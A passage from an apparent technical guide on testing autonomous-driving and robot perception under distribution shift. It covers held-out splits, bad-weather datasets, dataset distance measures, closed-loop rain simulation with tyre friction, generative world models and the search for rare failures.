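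Only real recordings combine all these changes as they occur naturally, but they don't separate the effects of each. In Yang and Bos's tests, lidar detectors became more accurate as snowfall grew heavier, and the recordings alone were not enough to tell whether the snow on the cars or the choice of streets was responsible.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the input, such as an image, and y the right answer. As before, P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution of the new data.

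In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, pedestrians may wear parkas when the first snow of the year falls, but the correct label for them is still "pedestrian".

In label shift, the classes change in frequency, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but each class looks the same, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Suppose a cyclist is three times as likely as a motorcyclist to produce a certain dim outline at dusk. In a city with nine motorcyclists for every cyclist, the probability that the outline is a cyclist is 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent. In a city with nine cyclists for every motorcyclist, it is 27/(27 + 1), or 96 per cent, but a detector trained in the first city will still report a motorcyclist.

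In concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, given an image of an empty two-lane road and an instruction to turn right, a driving model should make a tight turn into the near lane in Boston but a wide turn across the oncoming lane in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

A move to a new city usually brings label shift, covariate shift and concept shift, and each requires different data. For label shift, a team can often reweight its existing recordings to match the new label frequencies. Covariate shift requires recordings of the new inputs. Concept shift also requires correct labels from the new place, and the component needs a signal, such as a map, to tell Singapore from Boston.

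### Holding out places, dates and vehicles

Setting aside a random fifth of all frames is the simplest way to make a test set, but it gives badly inflated scores. Suppose a team films 500 junctions and keeps 20 frames from each. After a random split, almost every test frame has near-copies from the same junction in the training set. Detector A is right on 95 per cent of frames from junctions it trained on and 75 per cent of frames from new ones. Detector B, which has memorised less, scores 90 and 82 per cent.

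| Test | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames held out | 95% | 90% |
| Whole junctions held out | 75% | 82% |
| Operation, 60% of it at new junctions | 83% | 85% |

The random split understates A's errors in operation by a factor of more than three, and it also selects the wrong detector.

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark that scores planned trajectories on recorded drives from four cities. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They drew a new split with separate areas for training and testing, trained each model once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a plan that leaves the road gets zero.

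| Model | Input | Original split | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Camera and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| LTF | Camera | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | Camera | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion only | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The scores of DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages over three training runs on each split, and those of DrivoR and Ego-MLP come from a single run. Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its small drop in score indicates how much the different training data matter by themselves. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The version trained on the original split drew road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road. The version trained on separate areas did much worse on the hidden road, so typical road layouts can't explain the first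 version's accuracy.

Poh and colleagues also scored each version on its own test set, as a benchmark user would. This shrank the three camera models' losses to 0.3–2.1 points, and Ego-MLP appeared to improve. The two test sets differ in difficulty, so a team that changes its split can compare the old and new models fairly only on the same scenes.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain driving scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DrivoR's score did not drop on a test that partly uses redrawn views from beside the recorded path. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. The two findings may both be correct, since the models and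 the scenes differ. Memory can't account for all 11 points, because Ego-MLP lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh too.

What to hold out for testing depends on what will be new in operation. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), Lilja, Fu and colleagues made two kinds of split for systems that draw road maps from camera images. One holds out neighbourhoods in familiar cities, and the other holds out whole cities. In the popular nuScenes dataset, over 80 per cent of validation and test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, because its makers had split the drives by time. That split is adequate for testing car detection, since cars move, but not for testing road mapping, since road layouts stay the same. On the new splits, the average precision of some methods fell by more than 45 points out of 100. Since cities differ in difficulty, Lilja and colleagues recommend rotating the held-out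 cities and averaging the results.

If a company's cars will only drive on streets it has already recorded, it can fairly test on those streets, provided the test drives are from later dates and so include new roadworks and repainted lanes. To test performance with a new sensor, the team should hold out data from every vehicle that carries it, because each vehicle also has its own lens and mounting errors.

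Automatic checks can find some of the remaining overlap between training and test sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that computes a short fingerprint of each image and looks for similar fingerprints across the two sets. This finds near-copies, but it may well miss the same junction filmed at night from another lane, so the team should also compare where the images were taken.

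### Recording the conditions and matching the clips

The team should record each clip's time, position, vehicle, sensor model, calibration and software version, and the measured visibility, rainfall and road condition. They can calculate the sun's height later from the time and position, but they can't place a clip labelled "fog" on a severity ramp if nobody logged the visibility.

The team can also use the labels to match clips. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians within 20 metres and 70 per cent of those further away, in both summer and winter. If 80 per cent of the pedestrians in the summer clips are within 20 metres, but only 40 per cent in the winter clips are, the detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians in summer and 80 per cent in winter. The ten-point drop comes entirely from distance, so it disappears when the team compares pedestrians at equal distances.

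The best matches come from driving one route repeatedly. To isolate the effect of snow, a team should match those drives by the sun's height rather than the time of day, because at 5 p.m. in Denver the sun is still up in June but has set in December. The team should also base its uncertainty estimates on the number of drives, not frames, because frames from the same drive resemble each other. Poh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole drives.

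### The factor study

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested networks that steer a car from camera images, systematically varying five factors of the kind listed in an operating domain: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). Each test environment differed from the training environment in zero to three of these factors.

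The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings to match the car's position as the network steers it. A run lasted 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and succeeded if the car reached the end without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road. Each environment had 100 runs.

The models trained from scratch learned from 14 recordings of rural summer days. In changed conditions, the fully connected network succeeded in 36.9 per cent of runs, the convolutional network in 40.4 per cent, and the vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, in 57.2 per cent. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2 per cent.

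Other versions fed the transformer features from large image models trained on general pictures and reached 84.0 per cent with DINO, 86.4 with CLIP and 88.5 with BLIP-2. But BLIP-2 took 2.4 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO took about 40 milliseconds.

| Change from training conditions | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
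| Night to day | 67% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 83% |

The drops in performance are not additive. City and night together lower performance slightly less than either does alone, and Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some visible edges. One BLIP-2 model, trained on rural summer days, succeeded in 60.6 per cent of runs in a city by day and 84.8 per cent in a city by night. However, the simulator builds each environment from particular recordings, so the daytime city may have had harder streets.

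The extreme seasonal drops are also suspect. Only a model trained in autumn can show a drop from autumn to spring, and the only such model whose results Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on a single recording. The 85 per cent figure may therefore reflect the small training set more than the effect of spring.

Mallak and Maalouf varied the training data by season, amount and number of environments. With five recordings each, the model trained on summer data averaged 52.4 per cent success in changed conditions, compared with 50.9 for snowy winter and 45.4 for spring. When only one factor changed, the winter-trained model reached 98 per cent and the summer-trained model 65, so they recommend winter data where isolated changes are likely. This single-change comparison is weaker than it looks because each model was tested on changes from its own training conditions, and the conditions closest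 to winter may have been easier.

Mallak and Maalouf attribute a gain of 11.8 points to nine more recordings, but they compare five spring recordings with 14 summer ones. Increasing the summer recordings from five to 14 raises the result by 4.8 points. One autumn recording (51.5 per cent) gave a better result than five from spring, which fits their conclusion that the content of the data can matter as much as the amount.

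To make its training data more diverse, the BLIP-2 model was trained first on rural summer days, then also on rural nights, and finally on urban days as well. Success on rural summer days went from 100 to 98.3 and then 98.9 per cent. In urban rain, success fell from 80.7 to 78.7 per cent when the rural nights were added, then rose to 93.1 per cent with the urban days. Success on snowy winter days fell from 99.4 to 94.1 per cent when the urban days were added, which is a reason to retest conditions that seemed safe.

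They advise collecting data at night and in dense cities first, recording several environments instead of more of the same one, and specialising only if the vehicle will stay close to its training conditions. This is sensible for steering over a few seconds, but the ranking is a poor guide for a pedestrian detector, because other road users mattered little to steering and are exactly what the detector has to find. The factors are also coarse, with no dusk between day and night.

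### Real recordings of bad weather

Public recordings of bad weather are useful for a first test, but most of the well-known sets are several years old. ACDC (2021), the set that Agnihotri and colleagues used, pairs each of its 4,006 images with one of the same place in normal conditions. This pairing is its main strength, though traffic differs between the two images. Seeing Through Fog (2020) covers 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with camera, lidar and radar. Boreas (2022) repeats a route in Toronto over a year, which makes it suitable for comparing seasons. K-Radar (2022) includes radar that also measures height. MUSES (2024) has recordings from several sensors in bad weather and at night. S2R-Bench (2025), which Wang and colleagues recorded in Beijing, is the most useful of these for checking synthetic weather, but it covers only one city and one winter.

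These datasets mostly sort the weather into classes such as "fog" or "light snow", so a team can't use them to determine a visibility limit in metres. They also contain little data from the worst conditions, because drivers tend to stay at home or stop recording when the road becomes dangerous. If annotators work from the degraded images alone, they may leave out a pedestrian hidden by fog, and missing that person then doesn't lower the detector's score. ACDC's annotators could also consult a clear-weather image of the same scene. For other datasets, lidar or radar can supply some of the missing labels.

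Each new dataset is also recorded with a different camera. When a detector trained on one set fails on another, the cause may be the lens or the image processing rather than the weather. To separate these effects, the team should also score the detector on clear-weather images from the new set.

### Measuring how far the new data lie from the training data

Labelling new recordings is expensive, so teams often begin by asking how different they are. One method is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The team gives both sets a source label, trains on part of the images and tests on drives it held out. If ε is the classifier's error rate, the distance is

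d = 2(1 − 2ε)

An accuracy of 50 per cent gives d = 0, so this classifier found no difference, and an accuracy of 92 per cent gives d = 1.68. With 1,000 independent images from each set, chance moves the accuracy by about one point either way, so 53 per cent would already suggest a real difference. That difference may be only a compression artefact or a speck on the lens. The images the classifier sorted most confidently usually show what it found.

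Another method compares the features that the component itself computes. The Fréchet distance treats each set of feature vectors as a bell-shaped cloud with mean m and covariance matrix C:

F = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + Tr(C_P + C_Q − 2(C_P C_Q)^½)

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, F is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. F has no natural scale, so the team should compare it with the distance between two groups of training drives. Estimates from too few images are too high, so the groups need equal sizes.

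Labels are still needed when the distance between two datasets is small. If floods appear in one frame out of 1,000 and move a feature by five standard deviations, they shift its mean by only 0.005 standard deviations. The network may also produce the same features for a white lorry and a bright sky, and then no comparison of features can separate them. Under concept shift, the right answers can differ even when the images are identical.

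A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues makes the last point precise. Roughly, the error on new data is at most

error on the old data + ½d + λ

Here d is the largest difference between the two sets that models of the chosen type can detect, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one such model could reach on both. When Singapore's right turns conflict with Boston's, λ is large even if d is zero, and estimating λ requires labels from the new place. The distance d is therefore most useful for deciding which recordings to label first.

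### What MLEAP found in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, needed such measures for approving learned components. The companies Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE examined them in MLEAP, a project that EASA managed from 2022 to 2024. The slides from its final presentation (EASA, 2024) call a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the operating domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed as in actual use. A representative set of landings contains hardly any ice on the lens window, while a complete set needs many examples of it, so it helps to keep a separate set for each purpose.

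In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 for testing. They identified over fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, including technical requirements and the development process. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors. All gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret, but the team still found them useful for structuring an assessment.

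One project tested a network that detects aircraft damage in photographs. After the team enlarged the image set with altered copies, a plot of the images looked denser but covered less space. The project took this to mean that the set was more complete but less representative. The network's internal activity showed no difference in trends, and the project concluded that the network had not learned from the added images. The original set had 28 training images and three test images of lightning strikes. The detector reached 41 per cent on lightning strikes and 62 per cent on dents, against a target of 95 per cent.

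A speech recogniser for air traffic control performed very well on Airbus's recordings, which came from a few French airports, and poorly on public recordings from elsewhere. The consortium suspected overfitting and named the small number of airports, the audio quality and the type of model as possible causes. The public recordings differed in accents, microphones and noise all at once, so the test could not separate their effects.

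MLEAP also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on unseen data than on data already measured. Some bounds were tight enough to be useful for moderately sized networks with plenty of data, but the bounds for deep networks were too loose to support any conclusion. Such bounds generally assume that the unseen data follow the same distribution as the training data, so even a tight one would not cover a move to another airport.

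The consortium did not prescribe a method. EASA used the consortium's first findings in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper and expected the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

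## Building a closed-loop simulator for weather and unusual events

A closed-loop simulator computes each new input to the system under test from that system's own commands. It has five parts: a scenario description, a model of the world, sensor models, vehicle physics, and a connection to the system under test. Weather has to affect all five, although the easiest way to add it is to change only the rendered image.

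In one example scenario, a car follows a van at 50 km/h at dusk, in rain of 10 millimetres per hour. The van brakes for a pedestrian, and the car has to stop behind it.

### The scenario description

The scenario description is a file with the starting positions and speeds, the weather, and events such as "the van brakes 30 metres before the crossing". Rain needs several entries because the depth of water on the road depends on the rain rate, how long it has been raining and how well the road drains. The team also has to set the wind, the water on the lens, the wipers and the headlamps.

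ASAM OpenSCENARIO, a common file format for driving scenarios, has separate entries for precipitation and road friction, so a team can simulate a downpour on a road with dry grip without noticing. It is safer to enter the rate and duration of the rain and the type of road surface, and to calculate water depth, friction and visibility from those.

### The world and its road users

The world model represents the road, the buildings, the weather and the other road users, and updates them in steps of a fraction of a second. When it rains, the sky darkens, the asphalt becomes partly reflective, and spray rises behind the van.

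Rain also changes how people drive. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which the probability that a driver slows down rose by 23 to 29 per cent in rain. That figure doesn't show how fast people then drove, so a team needs traffic data to set its simulated drivers' preferred speed, gap to the vehicle ahead and hardest braking.

Simulated drivers that keep dry-weather habits can cause crashes that would not happen on a real road. Suppose a van 12 metres ahead of the car follows a path recorded on a dry day and stops within 12 metres, which leaves the car 24 metres to stop. The car is braking on a wet road (friction 0.5) and needs 27 metres, including half a second to react, so it hits the van at about 17 km/h. If the van had also braked as it would on a wet road, it would have needed 20 metres, and the car would have stopped 5 metres behind it.

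### The sensors

The camera image needs the streaks, reflections and lens drops described earlier, plus haze and a darker scene. The lidar loses echoes from the road because the wet surface reflects much of each pulse forwards, like a mirror. Some pulses bounce off the road to a vehicle and back, so a mirror image of the vehicle appears below the road. Water on the radar's cover weakens its signal. As with altered recordings, the same rain must affect all the sensors. If it affects only the camera, a system that combines the sensors can still locate the van from perfect lidar data, and the test will underestimate the effect of the rain.

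*GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) simulates rain in camera images of street scenes reconstructed from real drives, at rates from 0 to 13 millimetres per hour. It takes the number, size and speed of the drops from measured rain. At 8.5 millimetres per hour, the scene contains 1,190 drops per cubic metre. Single drops are visible only within about 3 metres of the camera, so the simulator draws streaks there and a patchy haze further away.

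A team can check such a model by calculating the rain rate from the number, volume and speed of the drops. The published settings for 1.2, 8.5 and 12 millimetres per hour give about 0.8, 6.6 and 11, so the simulated rain is somewhat lighter than labelled.

A separate image-generating network adds the wet road, the reflections and the dull light. It receives the clear image and the orientation of each surface, but not the rain rate. The road therefore looks about as wet in a drizzle as in heavy rain, and only the rain streaks and haze change with the rain rate.

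### Tyres and brakes

Suppose the rain hides the pedestrian until the car is 22 metres away. With dry friction (0.8) in the simulator, the car reacts and stops within 19 metres, and the test passes. With wet friction (0.5), the car reaches the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Wet brake discs can also take longer to grip, and a 0.2-second delay adds almost 3 metres to the stopping distance.

Many simulators that run hundreds of scenes at once use a bicycle model, which treats the car as two wheels that roll wherever they point. Such a car can't skid, so rain has no effect on its motion. Physics engines model the contact between tyre and road, but somebody still has to set the friction. Zhu and colleagues compared ten simulators, including the popular open-source simulator CARLA, and only their own, SceneFactory, sets friction automatically from the rain and the road surface.

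Zhu and colleagues measured how much a simulator's physics affects a driving policy, a network that turns observations into steering, throttle and braking. They trained one policy with the bicycle model and one with fuller physics, then tested each in both simulators on 64 new road layouts.

| Trained with | Tested with | Cars that reached their goal | Cars that collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100% | 3.4% |
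| Bicycle model | Fuller physics | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Fuller physics | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% |
| Fuller physics | Fuller physics | 80.1% | 4.6% |

A team that tested the first policy only with the bicycle model would have given it a perfect score for reaching the goal. The 99.5 per cent in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated cars carried on after a collision and almost half of them had one. Zhu and colleagues tuned the fuller physics to match another simulated vehicle, not a real car.

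The simulator's friction values also need checking. On ordinary asphalt, half a millimetre of water lowers the friction from 1.1 to 0.86. On another common surface, a millimetre or more makes the tyres float almost completely at 50 km/h, and the simulator sets the friction to 0.001. A car would then need nearly 10 kilometres to stop, whereas real cars regularly stop on streets that wet. Zhu and colleagues say they have not validated the friction against braking data. All the wheels in a scene also share one friction value, so the simulator can't put a puddle under only one side of the car.

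### Connecting the system under test

The last part delivers the sensor data in the format that the real sensors use and returns the system's commands to the vehicle physics. The car's software may also read the rain sensor, the wiper setting and the outside temperature. If these signals still indicate dry weather in simulated rain, the software may stay in its dry-weather mode, or report a fault because the camera and rain sensor data conflict.

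Many simulators pause until the software has responded, which hides its delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during every tenth of a second of delay. False lidar points from rain can lengthen the delay by giving the software more data to process. Until the team can run the software on the car's own computer, it should log the computing time for each command and delay the command by that amount in the simulation.

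Some driving networks output planned positions instead of brake and steering commands. If the simulator moves the car directly to those positions, the car stops as quickly as planned, however slippery the road is. The simulator therefore needs a controller to convert the planned positions into brake and steering commands, and a tyre model to limit the car's motion to what the road's grip allows.

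### A closed-loop test in simulated rain

Wang, Zhang and Chen used their simulated rain to test UniAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. In the first scenario, another car cut in 10 metres ahead while both cars were travelling at 5 metres per second. UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain of 1.2 millimetres per hour, but crashed at 8.5 and 12 millimetres per hour. In the second scenario, it approached a stationary car from 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and never crashed.

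The cut-in result is weak evidence about rain. Even in clear weather, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell to 0.11 seconds, so almost any disturbance could have caused a crash. The tables list one run for each rain rate. With the stationary car, the shortest time to collision was 0.25 seconds in clear weather, 0.18 in rain of 8.5 millimetres per hour and 0.25 at 12, so the danger did not grow steadily with the rain. Repeating every case with slightly different starting positions would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

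Wang, Zhang and Chen do not describe any change in friction. Leaving it unchanged would probably have made little difference to the cut-in, because wet tyres add only about a metre to the braking distance from 5 metres per second (18 km/h). From 50 km/h they add about 7 metres.

### Three ways to make the world

In a game-engine simulator, artists or programs place every object, so the team has exact control over all of them. The sensors stay consistent with each other because they all observe the same three-dimensional scene. The weakness is realism. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, note that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur. Building a scene takes a lot of work, but running it can take little compute. On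 one workstation graphics card, SceneFactory simulated 19,250 car-steps a second, enough for about 640 cars in real time. MetaDrive, an older simulator, reached about 1,390 on the same machine. SceneFactory's policies received positions and road outlines, so its figure excludes the time needed to render camera images.

Reconstruction builds the simulated scene from recordings of a real place, so it looks realistic. Gaussian splatting, the method behind GSRAIN, represents a street as many small, partly transparent ellipsoids and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. However, the reconstruction also keeps the recorded weather, including the shadows of a sunny day. The rendered images also degrade when the car moves far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the scene from there.

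To change the weather, Wang, Zhang and Chen edited the recorded images and then rebuilt the scene from them. The edits have to agree between cameras, but a general image editor they tried, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, added an umbrella above a pedestrian only in the left camera's view. Their own method scored 149 for distance from real rainy images, against 156 and 158 for two rivals (lower is better). They had only 161 rainy photographs for training and testing combined, so a difference of this size may not mean much. The score also doesn't measure whether the rain has the right strength.

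A generative video model, which many researchers call a "world model", predicts the next frames from the previous ones and the vehicle's or robot's commands. It can produce events that nobody has recorded, but because each frame is a new prediction, objects can change or appear from nowhere, and the camera views can contradict one another. As with edited photographs, a text prompt doesn't set a rain rate. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to generate four camera views together as one tiled picture (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Their tests lasted 8 seconds each, and they say that keeping the views consistent for a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

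| | Game-engine scene | Reconstruction | Generative video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over conditions | Exact, but weather settings may lack physical units | Good near the recorded route; new weather needs an extra model | Text, layout and driving commands; no physical units |
| Realism | Limited by hand-made objects and simplified weather | High for the recorded place and weather | High in appearance, with occasional invented objects |
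| Consistency over time and between sensors | Built in | Built in, unless image edits disagree | Learned, and weaker in long runs |
| Cost | High to build, low to run | Low to build from a recording, moderate to run | No scene to build, high to run |

A simulator can also combine these methods, using a reconstruction for the images and a physics engine for the tyre forces. This is probably the best arrangement for simulating rain on a road that the team has already recorded.

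### Waymo's World Model

Waymo announced its World Model, which generated the flooded cul-de-sac mentioned earlier, on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The company adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive worlds. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so the World Model can draw on events that Waymo's fleet never recorded. Further training taught the World Model to produce lidar data that match Waymo's sensors.

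Engineers can control a scene in Waymo's model through the car's actions, the layout of the road, signals and other road users, or through text. Published examples include a tornado, a fire, an elephant, and snow on a tropical street. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data. Waymo has a more efficient version for long scenes, but gives no figures for how much computing either version needs.

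The announcement shows that the model can produce plausible images and point clouds, and that a simulated car can leave the recorded route. Waymo argues that reconstructed scenes break down on such detours, but publishes no measured comparison. It also gives no error figures for the generated lidar data and no evidence that the driving software behaves the same way in generated and real scenes, and it does not mention road grip.

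Waymo could check simulated ordinary rain against its own recordings. A simulated tornado is much harder to check because its lidar echoes depend on how dust and debris scatter laser pulses, and Waymo is unlikely to have recordings from inside a tornado. The scene can still help test whether the car turns round or stops, but it can't establish how far away the car would detect a real tornado.

Waymo intends the model both to prepare its driving software and to provide a stricter safety benchmark. If the software trains on generated scenes, it may learn the generator's quirks and then do better in generated tests than on the road. Keeping some types of event out of training would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the training and test scenes would still come from the same generator.

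### Scoring perception by disagreement

A simulator contains the true position of every object, so a team can score a detector directly, whereas somebody has to label images from a real road first. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried measuring the disagreement among several detectors, which needs no labels.

In one CARLA study, a simulated car drove towards a stop sign at 30 mph and five detectors processed the images. The mean and standard deviation of the detectors' confidence in the sign were calculated at each distance. A run passed if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A further 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds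 of obstruction, including altered signs.

Dense fog and a sun low in the sky or below the horizon raised the spread most. Obstructions delayed detection, and combinations of conditions were worse. At night in rain, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and did not reach 0.75 until the sign was about 12.5 metres away. The published chart for fog and sun height covers one detector, YOLOv8, but Vassilev and colleagues report similar trends for the others.

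The main limitation of the measure is that it can be low even when all the detectors are wrong. If three of the five detectors give a sign a confidence of 0.9 and two give 0, the standard deviation is 0.44. If all five give 0, the standard deviation is 0, the same as if they had all recognised the sign with equal confidence.

In two drives with a real car, a person partly hid a sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and the spread among them stayed close to zero. At 10 mph, their mean confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was some 10 metres away, and the spread rose sharply. Disagreement between the detectors would have flagged the problem at 10 mph but not the worse one at 25 mph.

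The five detectors were all trained on COCO, a general photo collection, so they probably share some blind spots. Detectors with different training data, or a lidar to check the camera, would make the measure more useful. Even then, low disagreement should never count as a pass. High disagreement is a good reason to label an image first.

The real drives changed the obstruction but not the weather, so they don't confirm the findings about fog and light. The rain scenarios changed only the picture. Vassilev and colleagues judged them by the dry stopping distance, although they calculate 50.72 metres on wet asphalt with a very low friction coefficient of 0.25. Even with a coefficient of 0.5, their formula gives 32 metres. A sign recognised at 28 metres would therefore pass the test, but the car could not stop in time.

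### Landing and taxiing by camera

Flight simulators such as X-Plane model gusts and the aircraft's response to them, so a team testing camera-based landing mostly has to add the weather's effects on the camera image. Bougacha and colleagues' runway images from flight simulators suit open-loop tests of a detector, but a closed-loop test also shows how a detection error affects the approach.

Suppose water on the window shifts the runway two pixels down in the image. With the image format used, that corresponds to about 7 metres of height at a distance of 3,000 metres. The system calculates that the aircraft is 7 metres too high and steers it down. At 500 metres, the same two pixels correspond to just over a metre, so the aircraft gradually returns to the right path. If the water moves and the shift keeps changing, the system will follow each change, and the flight may become unsteady. An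 open-loop test would record an error of two pixels whether the shift was constant or changing.

In 2020, Fremont and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane to test an experimental Boeing system that follows a runway's centreline using a neural network. Their software searched for conditions that made the aircraft stray, and found some in which it left the runway entirely. They identified several causes and retrained the network, which removed some of the failures.

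Such a search finds faults that occur in X-Plane. Whether they also occur on a real runway depends partly on how well the simulated camera matches the real one. Cappi and colleagues found an offset between real and synthetic runway images. In closed loop, an offset like this would, if uncorrected, steer the aircraft to one side throughout the approach.

### Robot arms

For indoor robot arms, the changing conditions are lighting, objects and layout rather than weather, and teams can repeat simulated trials on a real arm at little risk. Tests on robot arms therefore provide some of the best evidence on whether simulators agree with reality.

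Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *PolaRiS*) built simulated copies of six real scenes in which a robot arm handles rigid objects. They filmed each scene for a few minutes, reconstructed it by Gaussian splatting and used a physics engine for contact. A new scene took less than 20 minutes of human work and under an hour in total. They ran each policy 20 times in every real scene and 50 times in its copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

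The simulator could not rank the policies reliably until Jain and colleagues briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. A test that combined real robot motion with simulated images suggested that the images were the main cause of the mismatch. Jain and colleagues suspect small differences in lighting and missing shadows. The extra training makes the simulator useful for comparing policies, but it also changes the policies under test. If the aim is to measure sensitivity to lighting, the training may remove some of that sensitivity before it can be measured.

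Video models avoid the reconstruction, but their quality varies. The open model Ctrl-World often invented things during contact with objects and ranked Jain and colleagues' policies wrongly. Choromanski and colleagues compared Veo's predictions with over 1,600 real trials of eight policies. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and made the same changes on real tables. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then the toys. The correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a correlation that high could arise by chance about one time in fourteen. The model also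 exposed unsafe behaviour, such as a gripper touching a person's hand as it reached for a block, and the team reproduced this with props.

Other results also support using simulators to rank policies more than to predict their absolute success rates. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance for another video model, trained on 1,400 real robot movements. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but still help to rank policies. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing toys did best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. For some other policies, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones but followed the same trend.

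None of these comparisons deliberately varied the lighting. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) did, using a programmable LED panel and a real arm in about 1,000 trials across six unfamiliar lighting conditions. A policy trained with simple image cropping did much worse under most of the everyday lights. A simulator or video model could predict the ranking of the six conditions in advance, and real trials with the same panel could then test that prediction.

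## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

In December 2025, power cuts in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic. The cars had handled single dark lights before. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, sometimes after requesting confirmation from a remote worker, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the main outage. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have passed, because the trouble came from the number of requests that arrived together. If the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 come in, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes.

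In June 2026, Waymo then issued a recall because its cars could drive into closed freeway construction zones. Roadworks are common on freeways, but this failure was rare, perhaps because it required a closed lane and another hazard at the same time. The San Antonio flood was itself a rare condition, while the power cuts exposed a whole fleet to a fairly rare condition within hours.

Ordinary test drives would seldom produce any of these events. Finding such failures and estimating their rate take different methods, and a method that is good at finding them may be useless for estimating how often they occur.

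### Searching for failures

The simplest search draws scenarios at random from the conditions the team expects in operation and runs them in a simulator. If the system fails once in a million scenarios, the team will need about a million runs to find its first failure.

Optimisation uses the results of safe runs to search for failures. The team describes a scenario by a few parameters, such as when a pedestrian steps out, their walking speed and the rain rate, and scores each run, for example by the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. A search program then changes the parameters to shrink the gap. If the smallest gap is 3 metres in one run and 1 metre in another where the pedestrian steps out earlier, the program tries an even earlier step. This method needs a score that worsens gradually as the parameters approach a failure. If the detector either detects the pedestrian in good time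 or misses them completely, the safe runs all score about the same, and the program can't use them to work out which changes would bring it closer to a failure.

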